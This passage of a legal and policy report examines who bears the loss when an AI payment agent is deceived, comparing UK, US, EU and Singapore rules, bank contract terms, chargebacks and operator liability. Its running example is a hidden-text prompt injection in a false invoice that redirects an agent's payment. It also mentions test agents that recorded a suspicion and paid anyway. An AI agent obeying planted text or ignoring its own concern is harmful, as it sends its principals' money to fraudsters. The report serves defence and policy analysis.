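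The decision gives firms a poor incentive, since a firm that ignores its alerts does better than one that reads them. It could also be hard to apply to AI agents, which may write down a specific suspicion before going ahead, as many did in the ScamWorld tests. A court might compare such a note to an unread alert, or it might treat the agent as having handled the transaction for the company. A company can avoid the question by making payments stop automatically when its agent records a concern.

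Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where a fault on a crypto exchange led one trader's software to sell Ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the seller knew the buyers were mistaken. But no human knew about the trades when they happened. Because the software could only follow fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer knew or expected when writing it. The programmer had not set out to exploit such a mistake, so the exchange lost.

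That test is hard to apply to an AI agent, whose developer never wrote a rule for the transaction and whose principal may have typed only one sentence. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, instead considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the price. Mance's test works better for AI agents because it doesn't require a court to identify a person who made the decision. But it could hold a principal responsible for understanding messages that no human ever saw.

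### The false invoice under UK law: was the payment authorised?

The small company can ask its bank for the £900 by arguing either that it never authorised the payment or that it was the victim of an authorised push payment (APP) scam.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, less up to £35 in some cases. The customer loses this protection if it acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with its security details. The customer must also report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

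RUSI points out that the regulations allow a customer to consent in advance, without approving each payment. The bank can therefore argue that the company consented when it gave the agent power to pay invoices. The comparison with a clerk supports the bank, because a company has still authorised a payment when a fraudster tricks a clerk who has authority to pay its bills. In *Philipp v. Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's instruction even when a fraudster persuaded the customer to give it.

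The company can reply that it consented to something narrower. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose who gets paid. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons also thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment goes beyond what the payer authorised.

The company's argument is strongest if the bank held the list of approved accounts and paid one that wasn't on it. It is much weaker if the limits existed only in the operator's settings and the agent logged in with the owner's password. The regulations require the customer to consent in the form agreed with the bank, and in that case the bank received an instruction in that form. Giving the password to an unregulated operator might also count as gross negligence. Connecting the agent through an authorised payment initiation provider avoids that risk.

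### Can a fraudster deceive a customer by deceiving software?

If the payment was authorised, the company must rely on the APP reimbursement rules, which took effect in October 2024. They cover consumers, microenterprises, and charities with an annual income below £1 million, so the company qualifies. The rules apply only to payments between UK accounts made by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for large transfers, so they exclude international payments and stablecoin transfers.

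The maximum reimbursement is £85,000 per claim, which covers more than 99% of claims, according to FF News' *PSR Confirms Its Decision on APP Scams Reimbursement*. The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. It normally has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it pauses to investigate. The victim must claim within 13 months of the last payment. The sending bank pays the victim and recovers half from the receiving bank. On the £900 invoice, the company would get at least £800, and each bank would bear half of the amount reimbursed.

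The rules define an APP scam as one in which a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying the wrong recipient. "Consumer" here includes a microenterprise. RUSI notes that the rules don't explain how the definition applies when the fraudster manipulates software. It concludes that such a payment may be too "authorised" for the protection covering unauthorised payments and "not sufficiently human-led" for the protection covering APP scams.

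The bank's best argument is the wording of the reimbursement rules. English lawyers long doubted whether anyone could deceive a machine, so Parliament provided in the Fraud Act 2006 that a false statement to an automated system can be a crime. The reimbursement rules have no matching clause. Victims are also expected to heed their bank's warnings, which implies a human reader.

The company has the better case. A company can be deceived only through someone or something that acts for it, and the rules clearly cover a microenterprise whose clerk falls for a scam. The owner also intended to pay the supplier, but the money went to someone else. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the legislation behind the rules, refers to payments made after "fraud or dishonesty" and does not require the fraudster to deceive a human.

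A bank that rejects both claims would also be inconsistent, because it has to treat the agent's decision as the company's own to defeat the first claim, but deny that deceiving the agent deceived the company to defeat the second. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears microenterprises' complaints about banks free of charge, would probably notice the inconsistency.

A bank can refuse reimbursement if the customer was grossly negligent, but firms rarely do. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms reimbursed £316 million in the first 18 months, 88% of the money lost, and rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. It is unclear how this exception applies when a bank warns that the payee's name doesn't match and the customer's agent makes the payment anyway, because the customer never saw the warning but chose to let software deal with it.

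Neither gap will close soon. In July, the UK government asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents, in a consultation that closed on 6 October. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) separately planned to consult on the APP rules in December and decide in May 2027. The published scope of that consultation includes guidance on the standard of caution but doesn't mention agents.

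### The same payment in the United States

American law treats consumers and businesses differently. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects consumers. Most bank transfers involving a business account fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code instead.

Regulation E limits a consumer's liability when someone else makes a transfer without actual authority. If a thief takes a card or password, the consumer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they report it later. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement can lose everything the thief takes after that. The bank has 10 business days to investigate, or generally 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime.

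Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies it to AI agents and concludes that the law presumes a transfer to be authorised even if the agent acts outside what the consumer intended. By contrast, Lande (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E.

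Both may be right about different losses. If a thief steals the password from the operator's servers, the bank should pay, because the consumer never gave the thief access and the official commentary treats transfers by someone who gained access through fraud or robbery as unauthorised. If the agent itself sends money after reading hidden text, it uses access that the consumer supplied, so Goodwin's reading is more likely to prevail. The consumer could still argue that the fraudster effectively initiated the transfer, but courts have not settled the point.

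The small company would do worse in the United States than in the UK. Under Article 4A, an unauthorised payment order can still bind a business that agreed on a security procedure with its bank, if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the fraudster did not gain access through its own systems or through anyone it had entrusted with payments. A company whose agent held the credentials would find that very hard to prove. The business has at most one year to object to a payment, and the bank may try to set a shorter limit in the account agreement.

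Courts have also considered which security measures a business turned down. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a thief used a company's credentials to send $440,000 abroad. The bank had offered to require two people to approve each transfer, and the company had declined. The Eighth Circuit ruled that the company bore the loss. A business that removes its second approver so that an agent can work unattended risks the same result.

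### EU law and the new payment rules

The current EU directive, PSD2, has much the same rules on unauthorised payments as the UK, which copied them. PSD2 requires the payer's consent but, as Ashurst notes, doesn't prescribe how the payer gives it. EU law gives no general right to a refund when a fraudster tricks someone into authorising a payment. The Payments Association (2026) cites official figures of €2.2 billion a year in losses from fraudulent credit transfers.

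A directly applicable Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on it in November 2025, with a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs a payment made in December 2026. The agreed text would make payment firms refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their own bank, if they promptly report the fraud to the police and the bank. That would not help the small company, because it isn't a consumer and the fraudster posed as a supplier. Payment firms would also be liable if they failed to apply required fraud controls, including the name check.

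| Rules | Who they cover | What the payer can recover | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, unauthorised payments | All payers, but banks can agree otherwise with larger businesses | The full sum, less up to £35 | Report within 13 months; refund by the next business day |
| UK, APP scams | Consumers, microenterprises and small charities | Up to £85,000, less up to £100 | Claim within 13 months; refund in 5 business days, or 35 at most |
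| US, Regulation E | Consumers | The full sum, less $50 or $500 if the consumer reports in time | Report within 60 days of the statement; 10 business days to investigate, or generally 45 days |
| US, Article 4A | Mainly businesses | The full sum, unless an agreed security procedure binds the payer | Object within one year |
| EU, PSD2 | All payers, but banks can agree otherwise with businesses | The full sum, less up to €50 | Report within 13 months; refund by the next business day |

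These figures are all for a payer who didn't act fraudulently and, in the UK and the EU, wasn't grossly negligent. EU countries can choose to give microenterprises the same protection as consumers.

### Banks' attempts to put the loss on customers

In October 2026 several of the largest American banks restricted outside agents, letting them see customers' accounts but not move money by themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. The American banks, like British banks, could also lose idle deposits to agents, and they have told regulators so.

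In November, banks changed their contracts too. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi's new terms hold customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts. If a tool is hacked or leaks a customer's login details, the customer is also responsible for what the hackers do. PNC and Citizens adopted similar positions that week, after JPMorgan and Bank of America in October. The banks say they won't reverse transactions that automated assistants initiate, including mistaken ones.

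Citi's customers don't take on the added liability when they use Citi's own agents. Citi can test and control its own software, which justifies some difference in treatment. But if the contract terms are enforceable, they make every competing agent riskier for the customer, however secure it is.

The terms may not be fully enforceable against consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement in which a consumer waives rights under the act, and the official commentary to Regulation E bars banks from increasing a consumer's liability because the consumer was careless. A bank can rely on its terms most safely when the agent made a mistake, since Regulation E probably puts that loss on the consumer anyway. The clause on hacking looks much weaker, because a contract can't override the law if the law treats the thief's transfer as unauthorised.

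Banks have more freedom with business customers, although they can't waive Article 4A's main tests for unauthorised payments. British banks can't contract out of the refund rules for consumers or microenterprises.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reports that regulators have begun to look at whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable through the new terms. Financial services lawyers expect litigation over agents to test consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

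### Card purchases and chargebacks

Paying by card gives the principal another way to recover money. In a chargeback, the card issuer reverses a payment under the card network's rules and takes the money back through the shop's bank. The cardholder usually has about 120 days to start a dispute.

Many chargeback claims depend more on what the seller did than on whether an agent placed the order. If the agent bought toner from a fake shop that never delivered, the cardholder can claim for goods not received. But the cardholder will probably lose if the agent ordered the wrong toner from an honest shop, because the shop can show that it delivered what was ordered. It is also difficult to claim that the cardholder never authorised the purchase. Goodwin explains that an American credit card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably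 covers an agent that went beyond its instructions.

American consumers can dispute a credit card purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin says this gives them more room to back out of an agent's purchase. In Britain, a card issuer shares the seller's liability for most credit card purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. The consumer may lose that protection if the operator buys the goods with its own card and charges the consumer separately.

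When a cardholder confirms an online purchase through the bank's security check, the card issuer normally bears any loss from fraud. If an agent makes the purchase while its owner is asleep and nobody completes the check, the shop can bear the loss instead.

### What operators promise

The operator's contract may offer the customer very little. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms in the US capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and sent most disputes to arbitration. Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, told Backbase that consumer AI tools "are not built for customer service or remediation", and he expects customers to turn to their bank instead. Banks have an interest in making this argument, but an operator whose liability is capped this low does have little reason to staff a claims department.

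Courts don't always enforce these caps. In Britain, a business that contracts on another's standard terms can challenge a limit on liability for negligence as unreasonable. A court might well reject a £100 cap if the operator had advertised its agent as safe for unattended payments.

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) notes that one payment may involve an AI provider, the agent's operator, a payment initiator, a bank and a merchant, each of which may call itself a mere technical intermediary. The customer expects somebody to take responsibility, "but every contract points elsewhere". A company choosing an agent should ask the operator what it will refund if hidden text redirects a payment, and get the answer written into the contract.

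### Who should pay?

Economists who study accident law often recommend putting a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This is hard to apply when an agent is deceived, because several parties could each have prevented part of the loss.

The case for making the principal bear the loss is that the principal chose the agent and decided what it could do. An approved payee list costs the small company almost nothing and would have stopped the false invoice. If the bank refunded every loss, the company would have less reason to keep such a list. But a small business can't inspect the model or test it against thousands of attacks. Ashfords also warns that people will struggle to trust agents if users bear the risk of every technically permitted payment.

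Making banks pay has the best evidence behind it. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, Frontier Economics estimated that Britain's reimbursement policy cut APP losses by £73 million a year, with the biggest improvements at firms that previously had the most fraud. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports no evidence that expecting a refund made customers less careful to a significant extent. In Zeltser's account, liability has pushed banks towards securing their customers' devices on four occasions, for example by recognising browsers and typing patterns.

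The British evidence concerns payments that people made themselves, though, and agents could change the result. Freshfields (2026) warns that firms' exposure could be large if regulators extend the 50:50 split to agents, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. A bank can check the payee's name and hold an unusual payment, but it never sees the invoice with the hidden text. If the bank covered every loss from a deceived agent, it would in effect insure operators for free, and those that spent less on safeguards could undercut more careful competitors.

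Operators can prevent hidden-text attacks most cheaply because they can fix a weakness once for all their customers. Suppose an operator serves 10,000 small companies, each losing an average of £40 a year to people who deceive its agent. A £100,000 improvement that halved those losses would save £200,000 a year. No single customer would buy it to save £20 a year, but an operator that had to pay the losses would.

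Full operator liability also has problems. A start-up may be unable to pay, and an open-source agent that a company runs itself has no operator. The customer may also have switched off a safeguard. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could hold back the use of agents unless companies have practical ways to manage the risk, including insurance.

Insurance could compensate the victim even if the operator went bankrupt, and insurers could charge less for agents with tested controls. But one new attack could work on every copy of an agent and produce thousands of claims in a day. Existing policies also may not cover these losses. American appeals courts have disagreed on whether "computer fraud" cover applies when a false email tricks an employee into paying, though a company might find it easier to claim if the email tricked an AI agent instead.

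Dividing losses by fault gives everyone a reason to take care and would often produce the fairest result. But investigating a £900 payment could easily cost more than £900, because someone would have to establish what the principal had allowed, what the agent had read and whether it had noticed a warning. Ashfords recommends that providers keep records of all this, which would help, but the operator would still hold most of the evidence about its own mistakes.

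Singapore has a simpler form of this for some phishing losses. The bank pays if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed in one of its own, the telecoms company pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The scheme excludes payments that victims authorised themselves, so as it stands it wouldn't cover the false invoice.

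For consumers and very small businesses, the customer's bank should probably refund the payment first and then recover fixed shares from the receiving bank and the operator. An operator could reduce its share by showing it had met listed duties, such as testing against hidden text and enforcing payee lists outside the model. The customer would bear a small excess, and more if it had removed a safeguard. Larger businesses can negotiate their own contracts and buy insurance. A company that runs its own open-source agent would bear the operator's share itself.
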